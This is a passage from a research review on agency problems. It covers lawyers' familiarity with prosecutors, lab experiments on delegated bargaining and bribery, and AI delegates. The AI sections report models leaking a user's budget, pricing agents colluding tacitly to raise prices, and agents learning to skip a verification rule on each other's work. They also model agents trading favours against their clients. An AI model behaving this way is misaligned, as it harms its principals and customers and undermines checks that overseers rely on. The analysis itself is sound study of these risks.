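The clients may also differ in ways the court records don't show. Someone who can afford a lawyer is more likely to have a steady job, which might persuade a judge to choose probation over jail. Paying clients can also pick their lawyer and dismiss one who neglects them. An older Arkansas study by Morton Gitelman, which Anderson and Heaton cite, found that each lawyer did equally well whether appointed or retained, although clients of appointed lawyers did worse overall. The Texas result may therefore depend partly on local pay and rules.

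### The effect of familiarity

None of these comparisons changes only how well the defence lawyer knows the prosecutor.

| Study | What is roughly equal | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalfe, Florida | The defenders' office | The cases, and how each pair came to meet |
| Anderson and Heaton, Philadelphia | The clients and their charges | Pay, staff, training, dependence on judges and familiarity |
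| Shem-Tov, San Francisco | The incident and, under the guidelines, hourly pay | The lawyers, the support they get and familiarity |
| Agan and colleagues, Texas | The lawyer's ability and acquaintances | The clients, the lawyer's pay and clients' freedom to choose |

Public defenders deal with the same courts constantly, but their clients in Philadelphia and San Francisco did better than appointed lawyers' clients. This is hard to reconcile with a simple story of insiders betraying their clients, since familiarity with a court is evidently not enough on its own to make a lawyer's clients do worse.

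Familiarity between defender and prosecutor could still do some harm. Suppose that better preparation takes four years off a public defender client's expected time in prison, but the defender's friendly relations with the prosecutor add one year back. A comparison with an appointed lawyer's client would show a benefit of three years, but the client's expected time in prison would have been a year shorter with an equally well-prepared defender who owed the prosecutor nothing. Familiarity might instead have helped, for example because the prosecutor trusted the defender's account of the evidence, and the combined benefit would then be more than four years.

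Higher pay probably doesn't fully explain public defenders' better results. In the federal courts, appointed lawyers earn an hourly wage, so they have less reason to skimp on preparation than lawyers on a flat fee. Radha Iyengar, whose work Anderson and Heaton discuss, found that federal public defenders' clients still received sentences about 16 percent shorter than those of appointed lawyers' clients.

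Comparing lawyers within one office removes many of the differences in pay and support. Anderson and Heaton describe a study by David Abrams and Albert Yoon of a public defender's office in Clark County, Nevada, which assigned cases to its lawyers at random. Each extra year of a lawyer's experience was associated with a sentence about 1.7 percent shorter. Experienced defenders presumably knew more prosecutors and judges, so any harm from those ties was too small to cancel out their gains in skill.

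Among appointed lawyers, however, more experience may go with worse results. *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh, 2026) studied a large Texas county where the assignment of appointed lawyers was close to random, and found that the lawyers who got better results tended to be less experienced. Long service might have made the others too comfortable with the court. But successful lawyers may also leave appointed work for better-paid clients, so that the experienced lawyers who remain are weaker on average. Either process could produce this result, so it is not good evidence of accommodation.

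### Changing who meets whom

To isolate the effect of familiarity, a researcher would need to change which prosecutor a defender faces while keeping the defender's pay, office and type of client the same. Routine staff rotation could do this. For example, an office might move half its prosecutors to new courtrooms while the defenders stay where they are. If average sentences then fell from 20 to 17 months in the courtrooms with a new prosecutor, and from 20 to 19 months in the others, the extra two-month drop would be evidence that the old relationships had lengthened sentences, provided the new prosecutors were no more lenient than the old ones.

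Rotating many prosecutors would help with that last problem, because each would already know some defenders and not others, and the researcher could compare how the same prosecutor treats the two groups. Sentences might also fall briefly because a new prosecutor doesn't yet know the local going rates, so the study would have to follow the courtrooms long enough to see whether the effect lasted.

No completed study, including any from 2024 to 2026, appears to have used courtroom reassignments in this way. The Florida office that Metcalfe studied would have been a promising place to try. A public defender there said she had originally worked opposite one prosecutor, but her division had recently decided to randomise the pairings.

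The COVID-19 pandemic also disrupted courtroom relationships. Torres's *Court Can Happen Anywhere*, which draws on interviews with 49 prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges in Milwaukee and St. Louis, reports that online hearings left them fewer chances to talk informally, which affected plea negotiations. But the pandemic also changed much else about the courts, so a change in sentences during those years would be hard to attribute to weaker relationships.

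An experiment could control these conditions more closely. *Mixed Repeated and One Time Player Games* is a plea-bargaining simulation registered to run from August 2026 to May 2027. Some players meet repeatedly, while others, like defendants, take part for a single round.

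## Laboratory experiments with human representatives

Laboratory experiments can provide two things that court and sales records lack, which are known payoffs and control over repeated dealing. Because the experimenter sets the payoffs, a client's or bystander's loss can be calculated by subtraction. The experimenter can also have two people deal with each other once or thirty times while keeping everything else the same.

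### Choosing a lawyer with a known reputation

Gilson and Mnookin had argued that clients who can't trust each other can still cooperate by hiring lawyers known for cooperation. In *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, Croson and Mnookin tested this on 86 students at Harvard Law School. Each student played a client and chose one of three "lawyers" to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The first lawyer always cooperated, the second, called the gladiator, never did, and the third followed a mixture of moves that the student set in advance. The table shows what a student earned over the ten rounds with each of the first two lawyers.

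| | Opponent's lawyer always cooperates | Opponent's lawyer never cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Own lawyer always cooperates | $5 | $1 |
| Own lawyer never cooperates | $7 | $3 |

Forty of the students had to keep the lawyer they first chose. The other 46 could switch before the game began if they had picked the cooperative lawyer and their opponent had not, so trying cooperation first carried no risk for them.

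Only 17.5 percent of students chose the cooperative lawyer when they could not switch, compared with 76.1 percent when they could. The share of cooperative moves rose from 39.0 to 80.4 percent.

The second figure is based on first choices. All nine students who could switch did so, six to the gladiator and three to a mixture. Among the lawyers who actually played, about 64 percent of moves were cooperative. With these payoffs, the average client earns $3 plus $2 times the share of cooperative moves, so the option to switch raised average earnings from about $3.78 to $4.28, still well short of the $5 that everyone would have earned from full cooperation.

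The option to switch lawyers could also have reduced cooperation. Suppose half the clients choose the cooperative lawyer whether or not they can switch, and the experimenter pairs them at random. Half of all moves are cooperative if switching is impossible, but only a quarter are if it is allowed, because every cooperative client who meets a gladiator then hires one too, and only pairs with two cooperative lawyers still cooperate. The option increases cooperation only if it persuades enough people who would otherwise have hired a gladiator to try cooperation first, as it did at Harvard.

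Croson and Mnookin compared their results with earlier games in which two people played each other directly and saw each other's moves. In one ten-round game, 42 percent of moves were cooperative, close to the 39 percent among students who couldn't switch lawyers. In another, by James Andreoni and John Miller, cooperation began at just over 60 percent and fell below 10 percent by the end. That matches the prediction that people stop cooperating as the last meeting approaches, although in theory they should not cooperate at all.

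The Harvard "lawyers" were fixed strategies that could not betray anyone, so the experiment tests whether clients will hire a cooperative lawyer whose reliability is certain. It cannot show whether a human lawyer would stay loyal, or whether two of them might run up fees together.

Hagmann and Feiler (2020), in *The Agent-Selection Dilemma in Distributive Bargaining*, found that people chose representatives who were too aggressive and did worse than if they had been assigned one at random. Either side could have improved its own result by choosing a less aggressive one.

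Disputes outside the laboratory can go the same way. Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013), in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, examined arbitration records from New Jersey and found that the use of lawyers became nearly universal over time. The two sides could have saved money by agreeing not to use them, apparently with no effect on the awards. The difference at Harvard seems to have been that clients could see the other side's choice and respond to it before the dispute began.

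### Intermediaries, prices and deadlock

Bazerman, Neale and colleagues (1992), in *The Effects of Agents and Mediators on Negotiation Outcomes*, found that property sold for more through an agent than when buyer and seller dealt directly, but that negotiations through an agent also deadlocked more often. Using a mediator, a neutral person who helps the sides agree, did not affect the price.

The commission could explain both results. Suppose a seller needs to clear $200,000 and a buyer will pay at most $210,000. Without an agent, they can agree on a price. If an agent takes 6 percent, the seller needs a price of at least $212,766, and the sale falls through. At 4 percent, $208,333 is enough. Bazerman and colleagues also found that agents took a smaller percentage when there was less room between the two sides' limits, which is what an agent who wanted to save the sale would do.

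An agent's effect on the price may also depend on whose price limits the agent knows. Valley, White and colleagues (1992) studied this problem in *Agents as information brokers*. Suppose the seller would accept as little as $200,000 and the buyer would pay up to $230,000. An agent who knows only the seller's limit knows that the seller would accept $203,000, and may press the seller to take such an offer. An agent who knows only the buyer's limit has reason to hold out for nearly $230,000. An agent who knows both can steer the sale to any price in between, and neither client could easily tell whom the agent had favoured.

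Yavas, Miceli and Sirmans (2001), in *An Experimental Analysis of the Impact of Intermediaries on the Outcome*, compared pure middlemen with intermediaries who also provided information about the distribution of buyers' and sellers' limits. Both kinds raised the price, made agreement less likely and lengthened the bargaining, despite fewer rounds of offers. The paper suggests that brokers may be useful mainly for bringing buyers and sellers together, not for helping them bargain.

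The higher price conflicts with the evidence from Stanford, where the same homes sold for less with a broker. Real brokers may be more eager to close a deal than participants in an hour-long laboratory experiment.

Agents also seem to waste value in bargaining more generally. In experiments, people who bargain face to face nearly always find the deals that benefit both of them. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, found substantially more inefficiency when agents did the bargaining.

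Hired representatives can also be more generous than their clients. *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* (Choy, Hamman and colleagues, 2015) used a version of the ultimatum game, in which one side proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Principals who had to hire an agent made significantly higher offers than principals who made their own. Several earlier studies had found otherwise, and Choy and colleagues attributed the difference to the agents' contracts and how much power the other side had to reject an offer.

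A generous offer can be good for the client, even though it may look like accommodation. Suppose there is $10 to divide, an offer of $3 has a 60 percent chance of acceptance, and an offer of $4 has a 90 percent chance. Offering $3 earns the client $4.20 on average ($7 × 0.6), and offering $4 earns $5.40 ($6 × 0.9), so a loyal agent would offer $4.

### A bribery game with fixed and changing partners

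In 1998 the German federal government issued a directive to rotate staff regularly in offices at risk of corruption. There was no clear evidence that rotation would work, so Abbink tested it in a bribery game at the University of Bonn (*Staff Rotation*, 1999).

One player plays a firm and the other a public official. The firm can offer a bribe of up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency, and pays 2 talers to make the offer. If the official accepts, they receive three times the bribe. The official then chooses between two options. The honest one gives each player 36 talers. The other gives the firm 56 and the official 30, and takes 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. Each accepted bribe also carries a 0.3 percent chance that both players lose all their earnings and have to stop playing.

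If the firm offers 6 talers and the official accepts and makes the harmful decision, each of them ends the round with 48 talers, 12 more than they would get honestly. The bystanders together lose 48 talers, twice the pair's combined gain.

The official could do even better by taking the bribe and making the honest decision, for a total of 54. A firm that will never meet this official again should expect that and offer nothing. A firm that returns every round can stop paying an official who cheats. Leaving aside the small risk of disqualification, the repeated-game condition says that an official will keep the bargain if

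δ ≥ (54 − 48)/(54 − 36) = 1/3.

Abbink and two colleagues had already run the game with 18 pairs who stayed together for 30 rounds. In the new experiment, 54 participants played each round with a randomly chosen, anonymous partner.

| Per round | Same partner | Changing partners | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers | −44% |
| Share of harmful decisions | 43.3% | 14.3% | −67% |
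| Average payoff, all participants | 29.59 talers | 32.22 talers | +9% |

The drops in bribes and harmful decisions were both statistically significant. Abbink reached the same conclusion in the published version, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*. If nobody had paid a bribe or made a harmful decision, everyone would have earned 36 talers a round. Corruption therefore cost the average participant 6.41 talers a round with fixed partners and 3.78 with changing partners.

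Firms rewarded officials more for harmful decisions when partners were fixed. They offered an average of 3.43 talers more after a harmful decision than after an honest one, compared with only 1.20 talers more when partners changed. Officials were also less likely to reciprocate a bribe when partners changed, though this result is weaker when large bribes are separated from small ones.

This is the most direct causal test so far of whether repeated contact helps people cooperate at others' expense. Both versions used the same payoffs, penalty and software, and the instructions differed only in the paragraph about how players were paired. By contrast, the two groups of defence lawyers in Philadelphia differed in much more than whom they knew. The test's one flaw is that the fixed pairs came from earlier sessions, so the two groups of participants may have differed by chance.

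Abbink had divided each session into groups of three firms and three officials without telling anyone, so even when partners changed, a firm faced the same official in about a third of its rounds. The firm and the official could not recognise each other, and corruption fell anyway. This suggests that repeated contact does little to support such bargains unless the partners know they have met before.

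Later experiments agree that staff rotation reduces corruption among officials, but disagree about whether it deters firms from offering bribes. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries were less likely to reciprocate a bribe from a stranger, and German firms responded by offering fewer and smaller bribes. *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (2020), in which officials had committed to returning favours, found that just as many firms offered bribes under rotation. Many did so in vain, because officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

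### Rotation as a remedy

Rotation cost the Bonn participants nothing. A real office has to train people for each new post, and may have to pay more for staff who can do several jobs. In the experiment, rotation was worth 2.63 talers a round to the average participant, so if it had cost more than that, they would have been better off tolerating the corruption. Abbink doesn't settle whether the benefits of rotation outweigh its costs in practice.

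Rotation also leaves some corruption in place. Officials still made the harmful decision in one round out of seven, even though they could expect nothing more from the same firm. Abbink points out that cities have bribed Olympic officials over a single choice of venue, with no prospect of further business. And rotation doesn't prevent one-sided neglect, because that doesn't depend on who represents the other side.

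Where representatives accommodate each other, rotating one side should be enough to stop this. A court could rotate its prosecutors while each defendant kept the same lawyer, who would still know the client and the file. The prosecutors would lose some of their knowledge of pending cases, so it would be best to move them before negotiations begin.

If rotation left everyone anonymous, as in Bonn, it could also destroy the reputations clients need to identify lawyers who cooperate honestly. But a reputation would be just as useful to a firm looking for an official to bribe, so it matters who can see the record and what it contains. A public record of past clients' recoveries, like the one Engstrom proposes, would help the next client far more than private gossip among negotiators about who returns favours.

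### Students and professionals

The participants in both experiments were mostly students playing for little money. The Harvard students could win at most $7, and the Bonn participants who drew new partners earned an average of about 36 marks (€18) for an hour and a half. Professionals should be more careful, because a lawyer who takes a bribe can lose their career. But favours exchanged over a career are also worth far more than what participants could earn in these experiments.

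The Bonn participants also had no client to be loyal to. Their instructions never mentioned bribery and called the two roles player 1 and player 2. Professional duties and the word "bribe" might have deterred some of them from bribery. In the earlier sessions, however, the damage to bystanders had almost no effect on what players did, even though the bystanders were in the same room.

Real relationships last for years instead of an hour, and the people in them can talk, explain misunderstandings and do each other small kindnesses. This should make accommodation easier to sustain than it was between silent players in curtained cubicles. The differences between the experiment and real settings have opposing effects, so it would be a mistake to apply the 67 percent reduction to a courthouse or an insurance office. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over than its size.

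The bribery game also differs from a case where two lawyers go easy on each other. The firm in the game acts for itself and pays openly for what it wants, so the game models a side deal with one disloyal delegate. Two lawyers with separate clients would exchange favours that are harder to see and to value. They would still need to trust each other to return those favours, and rotation should weaken that trust, but neither Abbink nor Croson and Mnookin put two human delegates with separate clients opposite each other.

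### Who gets the gains from cooperation

Cooperation helped people at Harvard and hurt them in Bonn because the gains and losses went to different people in the two games. The table compares the results when a pair cooperates fully in each game, using a bribe of 6 talers for Abbink's game.

| | Croson and Mnookin | Abbink |
|---|---|---|
| Pair's total without cooperation | $6 | 72 talers |
| Pair's total with cooperation | $10 | 96 talers |
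| Effect on everyone else | None | −48 talers |
| Who receives the gain | The two clients | The firm and the disloyal official |

In the first game the lawyers have no payoffs of their own, so whatever they save by cooperating goes to their clients. In the second, the official keeps the bribe and other people bear most of the cost of the decision.

Opposing lawyers can be in either position. If two lawyers who bill by the hour exchange documents without a fight and save each client $15,000 in fees, they are playing the first game. Suppose instead that both work for a flat fee and leave the case idle for a year. If each lawyer saves $10,000 worth of work and the delay costs each client $15,000, the lawyers together gain $20,000 and the clients lose $30,000. The same two lawyers could do both in the same year, and the trust they built by exchanging documents would make it easier to leave the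 other case idle.

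## Rewards, memory and repeated dealing in AI delegates

Two lawyers who leave a case idle save themselves work and still collect their fees. An AI delegate can also neglect its client, even though it seems to lack the usual reasons, since it collects no fee and has nothing better to do with the time. Neglect requires only that something besides the client's gain guides the delegate and that extra effort is a burden to somebody. Mutual accommodation also requires that delegates recognise each other, remember past deals and can retaliate.

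In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) argues that principal–agent theory and the common law of agency, the rules courts developed for people who act on another's behalf, apply well to AI agents. Kolt's example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user has not said which websites the agent may use, when it should ask permission, or whether it may pass work to other agents. People who hire brokers and lawyers face the same problems of discretion and hidden information.

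Kolt is less confident about the usual solutions of incentives, monitoring and enforcement, which may work poorly on agents that act very fast, on a huge scale, and for reasons people can't interpret. For example, a lawyer whose share rises from a third to a half has a reason to work longer, but software gains nothing from a larger share. If the increase influenced anyone, it would be the company that supplies the agent.

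*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) objects that this legal approach relies heavily on the common law and leaves out civil law and other traditions. This omission matters for deciding who is liable, but the conflicts of interest would be much the same in any country.

### What training rewards

Developers shape a model's behaviour mainly through training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes the later stage of this training as maximising people's expected satisfaction with the model's responses. According to *Loyal Agents*, most current methods target helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, none of which is the same as getting the client a good price. In a rental negotiation, for example, GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget and lease constraints.

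Suppose a tenant would pay up to $2,000 a month and the landlord would accept $1,700. If neither side knows the other's limit, they might settle on $1,850. If the tenant's agent reveals the tenant's limit, the landlord can hold out for nearly $2,000, which would cost the tenant up to $1,800 more a year. The agent has then neglected the tenant, although it earned nothing and saved no effort by revealing the limit.

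A trained tendency to reach agreement could affect an AI delegate the way a commission paid only on a sale affects an estate agent. If training rewarded a model for completing tasks, the model might treat a signed contract as success and walking away as failure. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* counts deals that are worse for the principal than no deal, but an agent could also accept such a deal because it miscalculated. A researcher could test for this by telling the agent that walking away from a bad offer also completes the task. If the agent then stopped accepting bad deals, miscalculation would be an unlikely cause.

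Small errors of this kind can add up because automation lets firms bargain with suppliers they could not afford to deal with individually. A loss of 1 percent on 5,000 contracts worth $10,000 each comes to $500,000.

A fee and a trained tendency require different remedies. A new contract may make a broker work harder immediately, but it does not change a model's trained tendency, though a developer can retrain the model. *Loyal Agents* proposes training a delegate against another language model, with a reward that depends on what the opponent infers about the client. The opponent does not learn during training, so the delegate might still reveal too much to someone who asks in an unfamiliar way.

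### The supplier's commercial interest

The company that supplies the agent earns money, and its interests may differ from the user's. Suppose two fitness trackers would suit a shopper equally well. One costs $100 and pays the supplier a 10 percent commission, and the other costs $85 and pays nothing. If the agent buys the first, the shopper pays $15 more than necessary and the supplier earns $10. A home buyer's agent has the same conflict of interest and may be tempted to leave low-commission houses off the list of viewings. The shopper is no more likely than the home buyer to notice.

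The supplier would not have to instruct the model to favour products that pay commission. It could test two versions and release the one that earned more revenue because it happened to choose more of those products. Changing the model can alter purchases a great deal. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites work by Allouah and colleagues in which the Fitbit Inspire won 45 percent of purchases when Claude Sonnet 4 did the shopping and 6 percent when GPT-5.1 did. The difference shows how much a seller's income could depend on which model shoppers use, though it is not evidence that either company favoured a seller.

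None of the experiments described here gave a supplier a stake in the deal, so it is unclear how much this conflict costs clients. A company that makes thousands of similar purchases can protect itself fairly easily by dividing them at random between two suppliers' agents and comparing the prices. A person buying one tracker can't do this and would have to rely on disclosure of commissions or on tests by someone else.

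### Who pays for effort

For an AI delegate, effort is mostly computation, which somebody has to pay for even though the model does not get tired. Many models have a setting that controls how much they reason before they answer, and more reasoning costs more. Collecting another quote or bargaining for another round also costs money.

Suppose another round of bargaining costs 10 cents and saves the client $5 on average. If the client pays a flat monthly subscription, the supplier pays the 10 cents and gets none of the $5, so it saves money by making the agent stop early. Philadelphia's appointed lawyers had the same incentive under their flat fees. If the supplier instead charges for each unit of computation at a profit, it gains from rounds that achieve nothing, much as a lawyer can gain by billing for useless hours.

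The supplier therefore still has an incentive for one-sided neglect, but the delegate does not. A client who controls the setting and pays what the computation costs would spend the 10 cents. Business customers can often arrange something like this, while consumers usually get whatever effort their subscription includes.

### Retaliation in repeated games

Accommodation between delegates depends on how each responds to the other's past behaviour. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played 1,224 games of ten rounds each. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 10 and the other got nothing. In a series with no fixed end, these payoffs could sustain cooperation if δ, the weight each player gives the next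 round relative to the current one, were at least (10 − 8)/(10 − 5), or 0.4.

In experiments by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one. When they told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would behave this way, it defected in every round. It started to cooperate again when they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes. GPT-4's permanent retaliation without that hint matches the simplest model of accommodation.

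GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round or when Akata and colleagues varied the chance of another round, so its choices did not depend on the theory's δ.

Affonso tested 25 newer models on 38 games and found that their behavior varied widely. The table shows how often three of the models cooperated in games where cooperation was possible.

| Model | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected | In the tenth and last round |
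|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Under 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro behaved much as theory predicts for the last round, but Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated more than half the time. A warning that the relationship was about to end would therefore affect some delegates much more than others.

An upgrade could also change how two delegates treat each other. Cooperation fell from 50.3 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent over four generations. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time, so part of OpenAI's decline may reflect model size. The overall rates are not strictly comparable, because nine of the strongest models played only against fixed strategies, once in each condition, while the other 16 also played each other.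 A model that returns cooperation will look more cooperative if it meets more cooperative opponents.

None of these players had a client, so nobody else lost anything when they cooperated. Cooperative models may still bargain hard. In games where models had to divide a sum, Affonso found that they demanded between 32 and 51 percent, whatever their rate of cooperation elsewhere. But Anthropic's models, which were among the most cooperative, demanded 32 to 41 percent, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more, so how much a model cooperates and how hard it bargains may not be entirely separate.

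### Pricing agents that collude for their principals

Fish and colleagues gave each of two competing firms a GPT-4 agent that set its price in 300 successive periods. The agents could not send each other messages. Each saw both firms' prices and its own firm's sales and profits for the last 100 periods. It also wrote plans and insights for itself to read in the next period. The agents' instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The currency was scaled so that each unit cost 1 to produce. In this market, competing firms that look only at the current period would charge 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92.

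The economists ran the market 21 times with each of two instructions, and prices ended up above the competitive level with both. The instruction that repeatedly told the agent not to undermine profitability produced profits close to a monopolist's. The other instruction, which mentioned that lower prices sell more, led to lower prices than the first. A firm could therefore raise prices by accident if it gave its agent an instruction with harmless-looking wording.

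Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' notes affected their prices. They returned to an early period of a completed run, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and asked the agent for a new price. Over 3,024 such trials, prices averaged 0.039 higher, or about 5 percent of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by almost as much. An agent's notes from one deal can therefore change how it behaves in the next.

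In another test, agents were told that profit received sooner was always better than profit received later. This should lower δ and make high prices harder to sustain, but the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without the instruction. Agents given the instruction were also more likely to write about price wars. As with GPT-4 in the prisoner's dilemma, making the future matter less did not have the effect theory predicts.

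When the economists repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79. Profits averaged 27.19, about 43 percent of the way from the competitive level of 22.29 to the monopoly level of 33.75.

The harm in these pricing experiments falls on customers. Each firm earns more than it would under competition, which is what it asked its agent to achieve, and an agent that cared only about its firm's profit might well set the same price. In mutual accommodation, however, at least one of the delegates' principals loses. The experiments are good evidence that language models can sustain cooperation without exchanging messages, but not that they would do so at their principals' expense.

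Reaching such a pattern through prices alone can take many rounds. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient pricing agents settled on a stable price in all ten runs, after an average of 195 rounds. Two delegates that met once a week would need almost four years to complete that many rounds. Delegates that can talk to each other might reach such a pattern much sooner.

### Keeping the same partner

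Most pricing studies keep the same agents together throughout, so they can't show what repeated contact adds. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) randomised whether partners stayed together. Four agents learned by trial and error which prices were profitable. In half of the 40 runs, each agent kept the same partner. In the other half, a program re-paired the agents at random every 50 rounds or so. The agents had a small language model attached, but Q-learning, a simpler learning method, effectively set the price.

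Keeping the same partner raised profits by 27 percent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly levels (95 percent confidence interval, 20 to 35 percent). The difference was positive in all 20 pairs of runs. Like Abbink's bribery game with human players, this comparison isolates the effect of repeated contact, which harmed outsiders in both studies.

Profits also rose when agents could not see their rivals' prices. An agent that can't see a price cut can't punish it, so retaliation can't explain the increase in the hidden-price runs that also had no message channel. By the end of training, the effect was larger with hidden prices, at 52 percent of the gap, than with visible prices, where it was 15 percent and no longer clearly different from zero. Arslan and colleagues had not planned this comparison, though the difference is large.

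A possible explanation is that partners who stay together learn from the same events. When one tries a high price, the other earns more at that moment, whatever price it is charging. Both may then come to favour high prices without either responding to the other. Arslan and colleagues tested predictions from this idea, and only about half held. If the idea is right, two delegates that keep learning from their deals could come to accommodate each other without any threat or favour, and an auditor who looked only for punishment would miss it.

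The experiment also suggests that some apparent punishment is ordinary competition. A firm maximising its current-period profit will often cut its price when a rival does. Where rivals' prices were visible and the agent could register the cut, this response accounted for a third to a half of what looked like punishment. Fish and colleagues interpreted their agents' tendency to follow a competitor's price changes as a system of rewards and punishments, but some of it may also have been ordinary competition.

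Results for language models that set prices themselves are mixed. In one design, when its instructions left out the rival's price, a model from the Qwen2.5 family earned more with a permanent partner than with a new one every round. The difference was about 40 percent of the gap. Models from two other families set high prices with either kind of partner. About half of the Qwen effect remained when re-paired agents saw only their earlier rounds with the current partner, so the rest may have come from agents being confused by a history that mixed several partners.

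### Recognition, memory and habit

In these experiments, agents either don't know who their partner is or rely on what the researchers tell them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, treats verifying another agent's identity and trustworthiness in an open marketplace as a challenge. A marketplace account can provide a stable name, but the company behind it may replace the model at any time.

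Memory also depends on design. Fish and colleagues explain that each call to a language model runs separately, with no lasting memory, so they had to supply the history and the notes. Memory is now a standard part of many agents. A delegate can remember a counterpart's favours if somebody stores a record of them and supplies it to the model.

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) examined how much such a record matters once two agents have formed a bad habit. The agents checked each other's software tests. A rule required each agent to see a complete log before accepting the other's work, but the messages were too short to hold one, and the reward favoured accepting work that was probably correct. Many pairs learned to ignore the rule. Cahyono saved 45 such pairs, from three models, then changed one thing at a time.

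After being told that the rewards had stopped, both agents still accepted in 56 to 100 percent of episodes, depending on the model. Erasing both agents' memories ended the habit in every pair. Erasing only part of the memory, such as past messages or private reflections, left at least some of the habit in eight of nine combinations of model and memory type.

When one agent was replaced and there were no rewards, the newcomer followed the rule, but the agent that remained kept accepting unverified work more than half the time. For GPT-6-Luna, the rate was 73 percent whether or not Cahyono told the remaining agent that its partner was new. If the rewards continued, many pairs soon returned to the habit. Each agent had learned a general lesson from its own record and applied it to strangers, whereas an exchange of favours between two lawyers depends on who the other lawyer is.

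The habit did little damage in itself. The agents could not accept any work without breaking the rule, and they were working together on a task, not for opposing clients. When Cahyono allowed complete logs and planted faulty work, the agents with the habit accepted only 2 of the 135 faulty pieces, so they had waived a formality but were not covering up each other's mistakes.

### Bargaining for separate principals

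No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of repeated contact between AI delegates that bargain for separate principals. Two studies from 2026 include some of what such an experiment would need. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), the same group of agents negotiates successive sets of issues, so trust from one game can influence the next. The agents vote on every proposal, which lets the researchers measure how many rounds an agreement takes. Speed alone does not measure loss to principals, because a quick agreement may still be bad for some parties.

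*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) comes closer to measuring that loss. An agent runs an online business for a simulated year and bargains repeatedly with the same suppliers. Each supplier has a minimum price that is hidden from the agent. Because the researchers know this price, they can measure how much of the available gain the agent captures in each negotiation and how quickly it brings the price of a regular purchase down towards the minimum. The agent has to keep its own record of past prices. But each negotiation starts a fresh copy of the program that plays the supplier, with the same character and minimum price, so the supplier has little opportunity to return a favour.

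A researcher could test for accommodation by having the same delegates bargain over the same goods, and randomising whether they keep their partners and whether they keep their memories. If a principal did worse only when the delegates had both a stable partner and a memory, the loss would be hard to explain as ordinary neglect.

### Two purchasing agents on Mondays

Suppose two restaurants, the Anchor and the Bell, each use an AI purchasing agent, and the agents meet every Monday to trade surplus stock. In 30 weeks of a 50-week year, the trade is the best deal available. In the other 20, a wholesaler would sell the buyer the same goods for $40 less. The restaurants take turns as the buyer in those weeks. Each time the buyer's agent ignores the wholesaler, its restaurant loses $40 and the seller's gains $10.

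Suppose also that training has given both agents a goal that differs from their clients'. An agent gets 3 points for making a sale and 1 point for finding a saving at the wholesaler. By ignoring the wholesaler, the buying agent gives up 1 point so that the selling agent can gain 3.

With memory and stable identities, each agent can do this favour for as long as the other returns it. If δ is now the weight on the next favour, an agent that is about to do one can expect

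−1 + 3δ − δ² + 3δ³ − … = (3δ − 1)/(1 − δ²)

which is positive if δ is more than one third. Over any two of these weeks, each restaurant loses $40 and gains $10, so both end up $30 worse off.

Without memory or identities, an agent can't tell whether it owes a favour, and its counterpart can't reward it for doing one. An agent that ignores the wholesaler loses a point today and gains nothing later, so an agent that maximises its points buys from the wholesaler. The agents' goals are still wrong, however, and if training had also penalised long searches, each agent might ignore the wholesaler even without expecting a favour in return.

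Forgetting and anonymity also cost money, because the buyer can rely on the seller's description of the stock only when the agents know each other. Otherwise, it has to arrange an inspection. The table shows the two restaurants' combined yearly cost if an inspection costs $15.

| Arrangement | Costly favours | Inspections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and stable identities | $600 | $0 | $600 |
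| Neither | $0 | $450 | $450 |
| Memory and stable identities, with agents that want only their own restaurant's gain | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Removing memory and identities saves the restaurants $150 a year in this case. If an inspection cost more than $20, it would leave them worse off. Correcting the agents' goals gives the best result, because a loyal agent would never give up $40 of its client's money to get $10 back later, however often it expected to meet the other agent.

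Agents that can still recognise each other may keep exchanging favours even when their partners rotate. Suppose δ is 0.9 and each agent deals with ten partners in turn. A favour worth 3 points is then returned after ten of the relevant weeks, so its value today is 3 × 0.9¹⁰, or 1.05 points, which is still more than the agent gave up to do the favour. Stopping the exchange would take at least 11 partners, and each pair would then make only about three good trades a year, which is hardly enough to build trust. In a simplified version of Arslan and colleagues' experiment, giving each agent about three partners seemed to remove most of the effect, but those agents did not record which partner they were facing.

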